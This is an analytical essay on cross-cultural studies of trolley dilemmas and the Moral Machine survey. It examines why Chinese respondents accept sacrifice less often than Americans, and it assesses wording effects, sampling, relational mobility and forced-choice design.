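Most people who answer trolley questions are volunteers, but Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas*, put the dilemmas to 3,000 randomly selected people, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia and China. In Switch, 81% of the Americans favoured diverting the trolley, compared with 63% of the Russians and 52% of the Chinese. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the 29-point gap between Americans and Chinese is about four points. Respondents in all three countries were less willing to sacrifice the one person in Loop than in Switch.

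Unfortunately, the three groups answered slightly different questions. Those answering in English and Russian judged whether the bystander *should* flip the switch, while those answering in Chinese judged whether flipping it was *morally permissible*.

This may have made the Chinese look less willing, even though anyone who thinks a person should do something normally thinks that he may. People often say they would act in a trolley dilemma while also calling the act wrong. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites several examples. Kurzban and colleagues (2012) found that 52.5% of people would act, although 65.7% thought acting would be wrong. Tassy and colleagues (2013) found that 51% chose to act and 43% judged it acceptable. If "should" works like "would" in these studies, the Chinese wording may have lowered the Chinese figure by 8 to 18 points. That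 could account for the whole gap between China and Russia, but not the gap between China and the United States.

The survey is better evidence about how each country ranks the cases than about how far apart the countries are, because the difference in wording matters less for the ranking. To find out whether Chinese people prefer Switch to Loop, we only have to compare Chinese answers with each other.

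### Nineteen countries and two apparent exceptions

In Many Labs 2 (2018), laboratories in many countries repeated published psychology experiments, including some on the trolley cases. Awad and colleagues summarise its results for 19 countries. Participants preferred Switch to Loop by a statistically significant margin in 11 of them. In six more, the difference was in the same direction but not significant, and in two it was slightly reversed. The difference between Loop and Footbridge was larger, and it was significant in 16 of the 19 countries.

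The two reversals look like chance results. The median sample was 149 people per case in the 11 countries with a significant preference for Switch, 59 in the six countries with a weaker result, and 39 in the two exceptions. Suppose that the true gap between Switch and Loop is nine points everywhere, the average that Awad and colleagues later found, and that different people answered each case. Chance would then reverse the order about one time in six in a country with 39 people per case. Eight countries had samples about that small, so one or two reversals would not be surprising.

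Many Labs 2 also tested whether the gap between Switch and Footbridge depended on culture and found no evidence that it did. Small samples weaken this result too, because a study that can barely detect a gap in one country is unlikely to detect that it is somewhat wider in another.

### Forty-two countries

Awad and colleagues collected far more answers through the Moral Machine website's "Classic" mode, which opened in June 2017. It shows the three trolley cases with a runaway boxcar as the trolley and a man in blue as the bystander. As in the car crashes, visitors choose between two pictures, but here they also see a written description. Translators put the text into nine languages besides English, including Chinese, and the team checked the translations by having them translated back into English. Chinese and American visitors were therefore asked what the man *should* do in wording as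 close as translation allows.

By March 2019, the team had answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries, counting only visitors who had answered all three cases and countries with at least 200 such visitors. On average, 81% of a country's participants chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. This would be unsurprising if the true gap between Switch and Loop were nine points everywhere. Even with only 200 people per country, chance would then reverse the two cases in fewer than one country on average.

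The 51% average in Footbridge is high by older standards. Awad and colleagues note that people have become more accepting of such sacrifices over the past few decades, with 45% to 60% of those born after 1990 finding them acceptable. They add that other features of their sample may have contributed to the high average.

The Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020) gives percentages for a few of the countries. In China, 58% of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch and 32% in Footbridge. In Germany, the figures were 82% and 49%. Acceptance fell by 26 points between the two cases in China and by 33 in Germany. Chinese participants were also much less willing than Germans to flip the switch, so an unusually strong aversion to pushing people cannot be the main reason for their low figures.

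These rankings compare national percentages and do not show that every participant ranks the cases. Each person gives three yes-or-no answers, and many people probably give the same answer all three times. In China, as many as 74% of participants could have treated Switch and Footbridge alike, with 32% accepting the sacrifice in both and 42% refusing it in both. The national order requires only that the other 26% would flip the switch but not push the man. In Germany, this minimum is 33%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher in both countries, because a few people will have given the opposite pair of answers, which offsets some of the difference between the national percentages. Still, the shared order may depend on a minority of people in each country.

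### One gap is steady and the other is not

Awad and colleagues also asked whether the gaps between the cases were equally wide everywhere. They measured them with Cohen's *h*, a way of comparing two percentages that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

They then plotted each country's gap against its sample size. If the true gap is the same in every country, estimates from small samples scatter widely around it by chance and those from large samples lie close to it, so the points form a funnel. With 200 participants, a true gap of 9 percentage points could easily come out as 1 or 17, while with 10,000 it would nearly always come out between 8 and 10.

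The gap between Switch and Loop fits this pattern. Countries with small samples differed a good deal, but the differences gradually disappeared as the samples grew, and the gap settled at an *h* of about 0.10. (The usual formula gives 0.21 for the average percentages, 81% and 72%. Either the countries with the largest samples have smaller gaps than most, or the team left out the factor of 2.)

The gap between Loop and Footbridge is about twice as large, and it varied even more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones. Chance should affect large samples least, so these differences must be mostly real. Footbridge differs from Loop mainly in that it involves pushing someone, so countries probably differ in how strongly their people object to pushing.

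Awad and colleagues infer from the shared order that basic cognitive processes explain the ranking better than cultural norms do, though they think culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for inferring a cognitive cause from a universal ranking. The objection is fair, because norms can be universal too. Awad and colleagues say that every culture prohibits at least some kinds of homicide. If societies everywhere teach children that using someone's body to save others is worse than failing to keep him out of danger, people will rank the cases in the same order even without an inborn tendency to do so.

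The steady gap between Switch and Loop makes a common cause more likely, since norms that arose separately would probably differ in strength. But many of the participants came from Europe and the Americas, so the data are weaker evidence that the gap is the same size across Asia.

### Why China and the United States are an extreme pair

Awad and colleagues give the American percentages only in a chart, but they can be estimated from other published figures. The United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice the one, while Germany is in the lower half of the European ranking. The American figures are therefore probably at least as high as the German ones, which are 82% in Switch and 49% in Footbridge. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, found that only Vietnam, of all 42 countries, had a Footbridge figure above 62%, so the American figure is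 no higher than that. The gap between the United States and China was therefore probably at least 24 points in Switch, and between 17 and 30 points in Footbridge.

Awad and colleagues warn that comparing only these two countries may exaggerate the difference between East and West. The chart lists the countries of each continent from most to least willing to sacrifice one person to save others, averaged over the three cases. The United States comes first in the Americas and China last in Asia, just below Taiwan and Japan.

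China also differs from its neighbours. Der Spiegel's *Würden Sie einen Menschen opfern, um fünf andere zu retten?* (2020) reports that just under 70% of participants in both South Korea and Taiwan would flip the switch. That is about halfway between China and Germany, so researchers who compared Taiwan with the West instead of China would have found a gap about half as wide.

In Vietnam, 66% of participants would push the man off the bridge, twice the Chinese share and 17 points more than in Germany. No other country in the survey had a higher figure, so Vietnam does not fit the idea that people in the East are reluctant to sacrifice one person to save others. Vietnam shares with China a border, a Confucian heritage and rule by a communist party, so none of these can explain China's low figures on its own. However, the Vietnamese sample may be unusual because the site had no Vietnamese version.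 Visitors from Vietnam had to read the dilemmas in English or another foreign language, and people who can do that may not think like most of their compatriots.

Awad and colleagues found more variation among Asian countries than among Western ones. They suggest that relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones, explains this variation better than an East-West divide does.

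### Smaller studies disagree about where the difference lies

Other researchers have compared Chinese participants directly with Americans or English people. They mostly confirm that Footbridge is the least acceptable case, but they disagree on whether Chinese participants are more reluctant to flip the switch, to push the man, or both.

| Comparison | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö | China 52%, United States 81% | lower in China |
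| Awad and colleagues | China 58%, Germany 82% | China 32%, Germany 49% |
| Rehman and Dzionek-Kozłowska | China 92%, United States 89% | China 25%, United States 61% |
| *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* | lower in China than in England | no difference reported |

In *The Chinese and American Students and the Trolley Problem*, Rehman and Dzionek-Kozłowska surveyed 70 students at a university in Texas and 52 Chinese students who had been living in Poland for about a year. The two groups gave almost the same answers in Switch but were 36 points apart in Footbridge.

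The study's version of Switch may explain why the groups agreed on it. The trolley was approaching a fork, with one person tied to one track and five to the other, and respondents had to choose a track. Because they couldn't stay out of it, the case is closer to choosing which group to save than to an ordinary sacrificial dilemma. The result is what we would expect if Chinese respondents value the five lives about as much as Americans do but are less willing to cause a death to save them.

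In another of their questions, a trolley was heading for one person, and the respondent could divert it onto a track whose end was out of sight. More of the Chinese students (83%) than the Americans (64%) said they would divert it, which counts against the simpler idea that Chinese people just dislike interfering. (The printed chi-square statistic for this difference is 36, but the counts give about 5, which is still significant at the 5% level.) These results are suggestive at best, because the samples were small and the Chinese students had chosen to study in Europe.

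*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a study from University College London, found the opposite pattern. The researchers asked 94 English adults how likely they would be to act in Switch and in Footbridge, on a scale from 0 to 100, then repeated the study with Chinese participants. Both groups were more likely to flip the switch than to push the man. The Chinese participants were less likely than the English to act in Switch, but the researchers report no such difference for Footbridge. They also tested versions in which the trolley would cause severe injuries with no lasting consequences instead of deaths. This did not change how willing people in either country were to act, so the preference for Switch does not seem to depend on anyone dying.

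Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011) gave Chinese and American participants 24 stories about sacrificing one person to save several others and asked how morally acceptable the act was. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Gold reviewed 14 cross-cultural studies in 2023 and called the evidence "rather mixed", though she thought it plausible that cultures differ in their judgements.

Gawronski and Ng note that Bago and colleagues found that participants in all 45 countries they studied were more willing to accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. That study did not use the Moral Machine website, so the site's pictures or visitors alone cannot explain the shared ranking.

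### Societies without trolleys

Awad and colleagues call the order universal in the sense that they found it in every country in their data. All their respondents had an internet connection and could read one of ten major languages. Winking and Koster point out that this leaves out most people in small communities that live by farming or hunting. Researchers have tried trolley dilemmas in at least three such communities and found different results in each.

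Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found that people in a Maya community in Mexico, much like people elsewhere, judged it worse to harm someone by direct contact and as a means of saving others. But the Maya participants did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions. The difference between action and omission does not distinguish Switch from Footbridge, since the bystander has to act in both.

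Winking and Koster used similar stories in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. In one, a truck is heading for five pedestrians, and a man stepping into its path would stop it. A bystander either says nothing as the man walks into danger or calls him over. The villagers rated both kinds of conduct as about equally good, whereas the Maya participants had rated both as equally bad.

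The village is also the most serious challenge to a universal ranking. In a first study, Winking and Koster asked 95 adults whether they would act, using Switch, Footbridge and two more familiar stories about a cattle stampede. In one of these, the bystander pushes a gate that sends the cattle toward one man instead of five. In the other, he pushes a man off a fence into the opening, which kills him and stops the cattle. The results were:

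| Story | Would redirect the danger | Would push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 93.5% | 78.1% |
| Cattle stampede | 93.9% | 62.1% |

In both stories, the villagers were less willing to push, but with about 30 answers to each version, only the difference in the stampede story was statistically significant.

In a second study, 120 villagers rated the bystander's decision from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Flipping the trolley switch averaged 3.70 and pushing the man 3.64, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Hauser and colleagues had earlier found a difference of 2.1 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect most of the time, so if the villagers distinguish between the two actions, they do so much less sharply than most people who have taken such surveys. For the stampede, the difference was larger (0.24 standard deviations) but still not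 significant.

The villagers' comments suggest that they understood the stories and cared mainly about the five people at risk. Nearly three-quarters of the comments gave a reason based on the number of lives. Across 480 ratings, only five comments clearly appealed to a right or to the wrongness of the act. One person said that five deaths would mean "a lot of work to bury all of them". Others mentioned the children who would lose their fathers or how few Mayangna there are.

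These results don't reverse the usual order, and they have some weaknesses. Among the 47 villagers who answered in two rounds of the first study, the share refusing to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%, and Winking and Koster could not say why. They also left out Loop, so they tested only the two ends of the ranking. Their findings still weaken the claim that all humans see a marked difference between Switch and Footbridge.

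China's 58% in Switch is low for a country in the online survey, but far above the lowest figure recorded. Sorokowski and colleagues found that the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five, and did so less often than any group in earlier studies.

Sorokowski and colleagues attribute the Yali answers largely to fear of revenge. When someone kills a man in Yali society, the victim's relatives may try to kill in return, whereas nobody is held responsible for five accidental deaths. A participant who refuses to act may therefore be trying to prevent further killing. That participant would be reasoning about consequences, although psychologists would usually call the refusal deontological.

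## Does culture explain why Chinese respondents gave different answers?

Culture probably explains part of the difference between Chinese and American answers, but nobody has established which part of culture is responsible. People in countries with values closer to America's tend to answer the Moral Machine more as Americans do. Collectivism, the usual explanation, has some support for choices about whom a car should spare, but little for sacrificial dilemmas. A more promising explanation for those dilemmas is that people refuse the sacrifice more often where friends are hard to replace, though the evidence comes largely from six Asian countries.

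### Individualism and respect for elders

In their Moral Machine paper, Awad and colleagues compared countries' answers with published scores for how much each culture stresses the individual (individualism) or the group (collectivism). Respondents from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group, and those from more collectivist countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young. The team links the first pattern to the value individualistic cultures place on each person, and the second to the respect collectivist cultures show their older members. Chinese and American respondents differed in the same two ways.

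The team also used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, to measure each country's cultural distance from the United States. The rank correlation between this distance and the distance in Moral Machine answers was 0.49. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put countries in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. Squaring 0.49 gives about 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ranking. Because the cultural measure combines answers on many subjects, we can't use it to tell which values matter.

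Respect for elders could explain why Chinese visitors favoured the young less, but not why they also favoured the larger group less. Because the two preferences usually go together, a good explanation should probably cover both. Individualism might, but one could just as well expect people who put the group first to save the larger group. Gawronski and Ng describe a study comparing Americans and Japanese people in which the researchers expected people who see themselves as bound up with others to be *more* sensitive to the greater good. Since individualism could also have been used to explain the opposite result, its correlation with these preferences is weaker evidence that it explains them.

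If respect for elders explains why Chinese respondents showed a weaker preference for sparing the young, the gap with Americans should be wide when one group is elderly and nearly vanish when the choice is between children and non-elderly adults. The national figures combine both kinds of crash, so they cannot test this, but anyone could check it in the public data.

### Where friends are hard to replace

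For the trolley cases, Awad and colleagues prefer an explanation based on relational mobility. Where relational mobility is low, people tend to keep the same friends for life and have few chances to find others, so they are careful to avoid conflict. Expressing an opinion that makes others wary is riskier there than in a society where people who lose friends over it can find new ones who agree. Accepting the sacrifice in a trolley dilemma seems to be such an opinion, because experiments have found that people have less trust in those who accept it and are less likely to choose them as partners. People in low-mobility societies should therefore accept the sacrifice less often.

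Visitors to the website answered anonymously, so fear of what friends would think cannot have directly affected their answers. Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure may also change what people believe, until some ideas become morally "unthinkable". They acknowledge that one could also predict the opposite, because where people change partners easily, they have to compete to be chosen and might be even more anxious to seem trustworthy.

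The team had relational mobility scores for 23 of its 42 countries. The table shows how closely these scores correlate with the share of participants who accepted the sacrifice, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Case | All 23 countries | Asian countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.59 to 0.99) |
| Loop | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.79) | 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98) |
| Footbridge | 0.64 (0.32 to 0.83) | 0.93 (0.50 to 0.99) |

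The relationship held when the team controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. This is evidence that relational mobility is not just another measure of individualism, though it is hard to separate four influences that tend to go together with only 23 countries.

The Asian correlations are extraordinarily high, but they come from very few countries. The usual test of a correlation *r* among *n* countries uses the statistic

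*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

For Switch, the published *p*-value of 0.004 fits a correlation of 0.95 only if *n* is 6, and the other two *p*-values also imply six countries. One unusual country can change a correlation based on so few, which is why the interval for Loop runs from near 0 to near 1. The non-Asian countries all have similarly high mobility and high acceptance, so the correlation across all 23 countries depends heavily on these six Asian ones. Mainland China does not appear to be among the six. If it isn't, the theory takes a pattern observed in other Asian countries and extends it to China.

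### Do people distrust those who accept the sacrifice?

Awad and colleagues point out that the experiments on trust were run only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. If people in East Asia did not think less of others for accepting the sacrifice, the explanation would fail in the region where it is most needed.

Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, tested this in China. They told 210 students about another student, LM, who had either accepted or refused the sacrifice in each of three dilemmas, one of them a trolley case. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the LM who refused as warmer (4.91 against 3.79) and more moral (4.78 against 3.57), but the LM who accepted as more competent (4.65 against 4.07). In China too, accepting the sacrifice seems to make people look less warm and less moral, though more competent.

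Jin and Peng then found that Chinese students adjusted their answers to their audience. They had 71 students prepare for a mock job interview, with pay supposedly depending on how well they did. Those applying to be a restaurant manager, a role that seems to call for competence more than warmth, rated sacrifice as more appropriate than those applying to be a receptionist at a mental health centre (3.82 against 2.96 out of 7). In a second experiment, which gave 64 students only the Footbridge dilemma, the averages were 3.31 and 1.81, and the difference seemed to depend on what applicants thought the recruiter wanted to hear. But Jin and Peng cite an earlier study in which Americans and Germans also changed their answers to make the right impression. The pressure to look warm could explain a gap between China and the United States only if it were stronger in China, and these experiments did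 not compare the two countries.

A much larger study suggests that the distrust is widespread. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto and their colleagues recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries, including China, South Korea and Singapore. Participants read about leaders who took a side in a dilemma about COVID-19, such as whether to give young patients priority for scarce ventilators. Across the whole sample, people had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to help more. They were also less willing to vote for such leaders in a task where the winner would control a charitable donation and could keep some of the money. According to *Pandemic choices* (2021), a press release about the study, the distrust remained after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the policy.

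Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that people placed more trust in partners who agreed with them about a moral dilemma. Their 930 North American participants could entrust up to ten credits to a partner after learning whether the partner accepted the sacrifice in a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital. Participants who accepted the sacrifice themselves gave about 2.7 credits more to partners who also accepted it than to partners who refused, while participants who refused gave about 1.5 credits more to partners who also refused. Most participants accepted the sacrifice, so accepting partners received more on average. In a pilot study, people also trusted those who shared their answer to Footbridge.

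This complicates the relational mobility explanation. About four in five participants worldwide accept the sacrifice in Switch, and even in China a majority does. If people mainly trust those who agree with them, refusing is the socially risky answer, and people who cannot easily replace their friends should accept the sacrifice more often. Yet the correlation for Switch is strong and in the opposite direction. The explanation could still be right if people think less of someone for accepting the sacrifice even when they would accept it themselves. The results on pandemic leaders suggest that they might, but trusting a politician is not the same as trusting a friend. Jin and Peng's ratings don't settle this, because their analysis doesn't account for participants' own answers.

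The distrust can influence people even if it isn't justified. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) reports that players in an economic game expected people who refused to drop a man through a trapdoor to be more trustworthy than those who agreed to do it, but those who refused were not actually more trustworthy.

### A test of collectivism in 45 countries

Bago and colleagues tested collectivism directly, and registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. They predicted that people in collectivist cultures would show lower acceptance overall and react more strongly when the agent used personal force and intended the harm, reasoning that guilt and shame matter more in such cultures. They worked with 140 laboratories in 45 countries, and 27,502 people, with an average age of 26, completed the survey.

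Each participant read one trolley dilemma and then one with the same structure about people on a speedboat and others drowning in the sea. They rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 9. One experiment compared pushing the man off the footbridge with a pole to dropping him through a trapdoor. The other used Switch, Loop, Footbridge and the story in which the agent knocks a man to his death on the way to a switch. These four cover every combination of force and intended harm, so the team could test for an interaction, meaning that the two together lower acceptance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

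The team excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma (53%). Others failed questions about the story, found the material confusing or were not native speakers of the survey language. Confusion was more common in the Eastern group (19%) than in the Western one (9%). The groups are the Moral Machine's clusters, so "Eastern" again includes countries outside East Asia.

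| Trolley dilemmas, main analysis | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the personal-force test | 381 | 622 | 566 |
| Drop in rating when the agent uses force | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Participants in the interaction test | 323 | 690 | 2,971 |
| Extra drop when force and intention combine | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Bayes factor for the interaction | 0.6 | 9.4 | about 150 billion |

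A Bayes factor shows how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The team counted values above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, values below 0.1 as strong evidence against one, and those in between as inconclusive. There was strong evidence for an effect of personal force in every group, in both the trolley and the speedboat stories. In the trolley version, the drop in approval was somewhat larger in the Eastern group than in the Western one, but the margins of error overlap.

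The Southern result for the interaction between force and intention fell just short of the threshold, and the Eastern result was uninformative. The team had planned for 1,800 participants per group but reached that number only in the West. When it included people who already knew such dilemmas, the Southern evidence became overwhelming, and the Eastern estimate rose to 0.85 but was still inconclusive. With no exclusions at all, the Eastern evidence for the trolley version also became strong. In the speedboat version, the Eastern and Southern results were inconclusive in every analysis. These results therefore do not show that people in the East do not care about the combination of force and intention.

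The results on collectivism were also mostly inconclusive. In its main analysis, the team could not establish whether force and intention matter more in collectivist countries, though one analysis without exclusions gave moderate support for this in the speedboat version. The team found no evidence that people in collectivist countries rated sacrifice as less acceptable overall, but it found strong evidence that people who scored higher on "vertical" individualism, which combines independence with competition for status, rated it as more acceptable. Competitiveness may matter more than individualism itself.

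The Moral Machine's correlation with individualism may still be sound, because it concerns priority choices rather than sacrificial dilemmas. People in an individualistic country could care more about the number of lives saved without being more willing to kill someone to save more people. The two studies also have different samples, and the Moral Machine's comparison of 130 countries makes a modest correlation much easier to detect. Together, the studies give little reason to attribute Chinese respondents' reluctance in Switch or Footbridge to collectivism.

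The ranking in the 42-country trolley study doesn't follow individualism closely either. Russia ranks near the bottom among European countries, and Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, describe its culture as having features typical of Eastern collectivism, though they warn against applying Russian results to China or Japan. But Denmark ranks just above Russia and Austria ranks below it, and both are usually classed as individualistic.

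### What comparing countries cannot show

Each country counts as one case in these correlations, no matter how many of its people answered. Having 70,000 participants makes the national percentages more precise, but the relational mobility analysis still has only 23 cases.

Even a sample size of 23 overstates the evidence, because neighbouring countries are not independent. East Asian countries have exchanged people, religions and institutions for centuries. If low relational mobility and reluctance to sacrifice both spread through that shared history, they would appear together across the region even if neither affected the other. Six Asian countries might then provide only as much evidence as two or three independent cases.

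A pattern across countries also may not hold among the people within them. People in countries where friends are hard to replace may refuse more often on average, even if those with the fewest alternatives refuse no more often than their neighbours. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers would need to ask individuals in several countries about their own friendships as well as the trolley dilemma. Bago and colleagues measured each participant's individualism and collectivism for a similar reason, but they list social mobility among the factors they did not examine.

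A correlation across many countries may not hold for China. Awad and colleagues found that visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who cross illegally. By that pattern, Chinese visitors should have been more forgiving of jaywalkers than Americans, but they were probably stricter. The team also found that visitors from more unequal countries favoured people of high status more strongly. This correlation fits better, because China and the United States are both fairly unequal and barely differ on status.

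### Fate, interference and other people's opinions

A direct comparison of Chinese and Western participants avoids some of these problems if language does not distort it. Research cited in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* found that people accept sacrifice more readily when they read a dilemma in a second language. Chinese visitors who used the English version of the Moral Machine website would therefore have made China look more willing to sacrifice and narrowed its gap with the West. The University College London study itself used a Mandarin translation and still found Chinese participants less willing to flip the switch than English participants.

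Belief in fate might also lead people to leave the trolley alone, but neither this study, nor Bago and colleagues, nor Awad and colleagues measured it. Indirect evidence suggests otherwise. When Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) asked Chinese participants why they would not flip the switch, the most common reason was that they had no right to intervene, which concerns permission rather than fate. Chinese students in Rehman and Dzionek-Kozłowska's survey were also more willing than Americans to divert a trolley onto a track whose end they could not see. A general dislike of interfering is no more convincing as an explanation, because Western countries showed a stronger preference than others for keeping the Moral Machine's car on course.

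Believing that one has no right to intervene suggests a worry about what others would think, and the London researchers have some evidence on this. They asked participants how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they themselves would be to act. The Chinese and English participants gave similar estimates, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act, by about 0.28 of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants may have given more weight to the people who would disapprove.

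This fits the idea that Chinese people have more to lose by offending others, but the researchers call that explanation speculative. The difference between the groups across all questions combined was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075). The interaction behind their interpretation was small and only just significant (*p* = 0.042), and the Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger and included a larger share of women. The study also didn't measure how much participants cared about disapproval. In a better test, researchers would ask participants about this and about how easily they could replace the friends they might lose.

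## How far do the samples and the forced choice limit the results?

Sampling probably does not explain the gap between Chinese and American answers to the trolley cases, because a survey with random samples found a similar gap. The evidence on self-driving cars is weaker. The Moral Machine team compared its American visitors with census data but did not do the same for China. The site also made everyone choose which group to spare. When Americans and Britons could answer that a car should treat people equally, most chose that answer for age, sex and status.

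### Who answered

Everyone in the data chose to visit the website. In the trolley mode, about 20,000 users filled in an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues report that 75% of them were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. All three were true of 36%. They leaned left politically, and most were not very religious. The people who answered the car-crash dilemmas were similar. About 70% of those surveyed were men, and Kim and colleagues note that most were under 30.

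These figures combine all the countries, so they don't show whether Chinese visitors differed from American ones. Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018) for the car study gives the sizes of the smallest and largest country samples without naming the countries. Awad and colleagues name the United States first among the countries with the most visitors, so the largest sample, of 448,125 people, may well be American.

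The size of the Chinese sample hardly matters for the trolley cases. The team required at least 200 people per country, and even with 200, the margin of error on China's 58% in Switch would be about seven points, far less than China's 24-point gap with Germany. The car results require a larger sample because the gap between China and the United States is only seven points. If 100 visitors each judged two age crashes, the margin of error would be about as large as that gap. With 2,000 visitors, it would fall below two points.

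It is also unclear how Chinese visitors found the site. The Chinese version opened in the winter of 2016–17, after the biggest wave of visitors, which came from Reddit in early October. Awad and Dsouza recall other waves from YouTube, Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. Mainland China blocks YouTube and Twitter, so few people there can have come directly from those two sites.

Some people in China get around internet blocks with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Because the site located visitors by IP address, it would have counted these people under that other country. If they hold more Western views than their neighbours, leaving them out of the Chinese sample makes Chinese and American views look more different than they are.

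### Could selection explain the gap?

Selection could also hide part of a real gap. Young graduates who follow technology news may resemble each other across borders more than they resemble older people in their own countries. A smaller share of people was online in China than in the United States, so the Chinese sample probably missed more of the population, including many older people in the countryside. If those people favour the young less than Chinese students do, the true gap is wider than the one measured on the website.

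The mix of visitors from the two countries would have to differ a great deal to produce the whole gap. None of the traits in the car survey changed the probability of a favoured choice by as much as ten percentage points. If the share of men were 20 points higher among Chinese visitors than among American ones, the Chinese figure would move by less than two points (0.2 × 10), compared with gaps of seven points on age and five on number. But several such differences could add up, and the survey left out some traits, such as willingness to finish a quiz about fatal car crashes.

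Awad and colleagues argue that their visitors resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars and to have opinions about them. Even if they do, comparing these enthusiasts in China and the United States doesn't show how the two populations differ.

The Moral Machine team's reweighting of the American answers is a better defence. The team divided the surveyed Americans into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, then weighted each group by its share of the population in census data. Twenty groups had no visitors, but these contain less than 4% of the population. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. The method assumes that visitors to the site think like non-visitors in the same group, which the team calls a strong assumption. The team did not reweight the answers from the other 129 countries.

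Some visitors may also have been unable to tell who the characters were. Those who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. If few Chinese visitors opened them, China's preferences would look weaker for reasons unrelated to moral views. But the three clusters of countries stayed almost the same when the team used only answers based on the pictures, so use of the descriptions is unlikely to be the main source of national differences.

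The team also points out that its groups of countries match known cultural regions far better than random groups do. This shows that answers differ systematically between regions, but the cause need not be a difference in moral views. Visitors arrived through regional channels such as VK, so the kind of person who took part may also have differed by region.

Ahlenius and Tännsjö's survey used random samples, which are a better test. In it, 52% of Chinese respondents and 81% of Americans accepted the sacrifice in Switch, close to the website's figures of 58% for China and probably 82% or more for the United States. The survey's different wording in Chinese weakens the comparison. Still, if the website's visitors were badly unrepresentative on this question, its figures would probably not be so close to the survey's.

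### What if a car could treat people equally?

Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine found unequal preferences because it gave visitors no way to choose equal treatment. Visitors who think a car should ignore sex still have to choose whether the men or the women die.

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in samples meant to match the American and British populations in age, gender and ethnicity, though older people were slightly underrepresented. They dropped 647 who failed attention checks, which left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. About half of these had to say which group a self-driving car should kill to save the other, with one question for each of eight attributes, and no questions about pets. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

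The forced answers closely matched the worldwide Moral Machine results. The site's main preferences are therefore not limited to the young men who dominated it, at least in these two countries. But when people could choose equality, it was the most common answer on every attribute except the number of lives. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equality wanted the car to treat men and women equally. About 80% chose equality on age.

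"Treat equally" sounds pleasant partly because it doesn't mention that anyone dies. In a second study, 843 Americans from an online panel saw a blunter third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it when the people differed in gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%). But 53.1% preferred to spare pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

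In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered people's characteristics, such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had set black people against white people, it might have measured a racial bias, but that nobody should conclude from such a result that people want racist cars.

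### The Moral Machine team's reply

In its published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objects that the first study used "kill" in the first two options but not in the third, which was equal treatment. The team argues that equal treatment could just as well be described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". With blunter wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but large majorities still chose it on gender, fitness and status.

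The team also argues that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have chosen by something else, such as the traffic signals, and that the effect of age would have been close to zero if millions had done so. The measured effect shows that not everyone ignored age, but a great many people may still have done so. Suppose that some visitors ignore age, and so spare each side equally often, while all the others always spare the younger side. The AMCE then equals the share of visitors who always spare the younger side, which would be 49% in the United States and 35% in China. About half of American visitors and two-thirds of Chinese visitors would then be ignoring age.

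Nobody knows whether the visitors divided in this way. If they did, China's weaker preference for the young would come entirely from having more people who think age should not count, and we could not infer anything from it about respect for elders.

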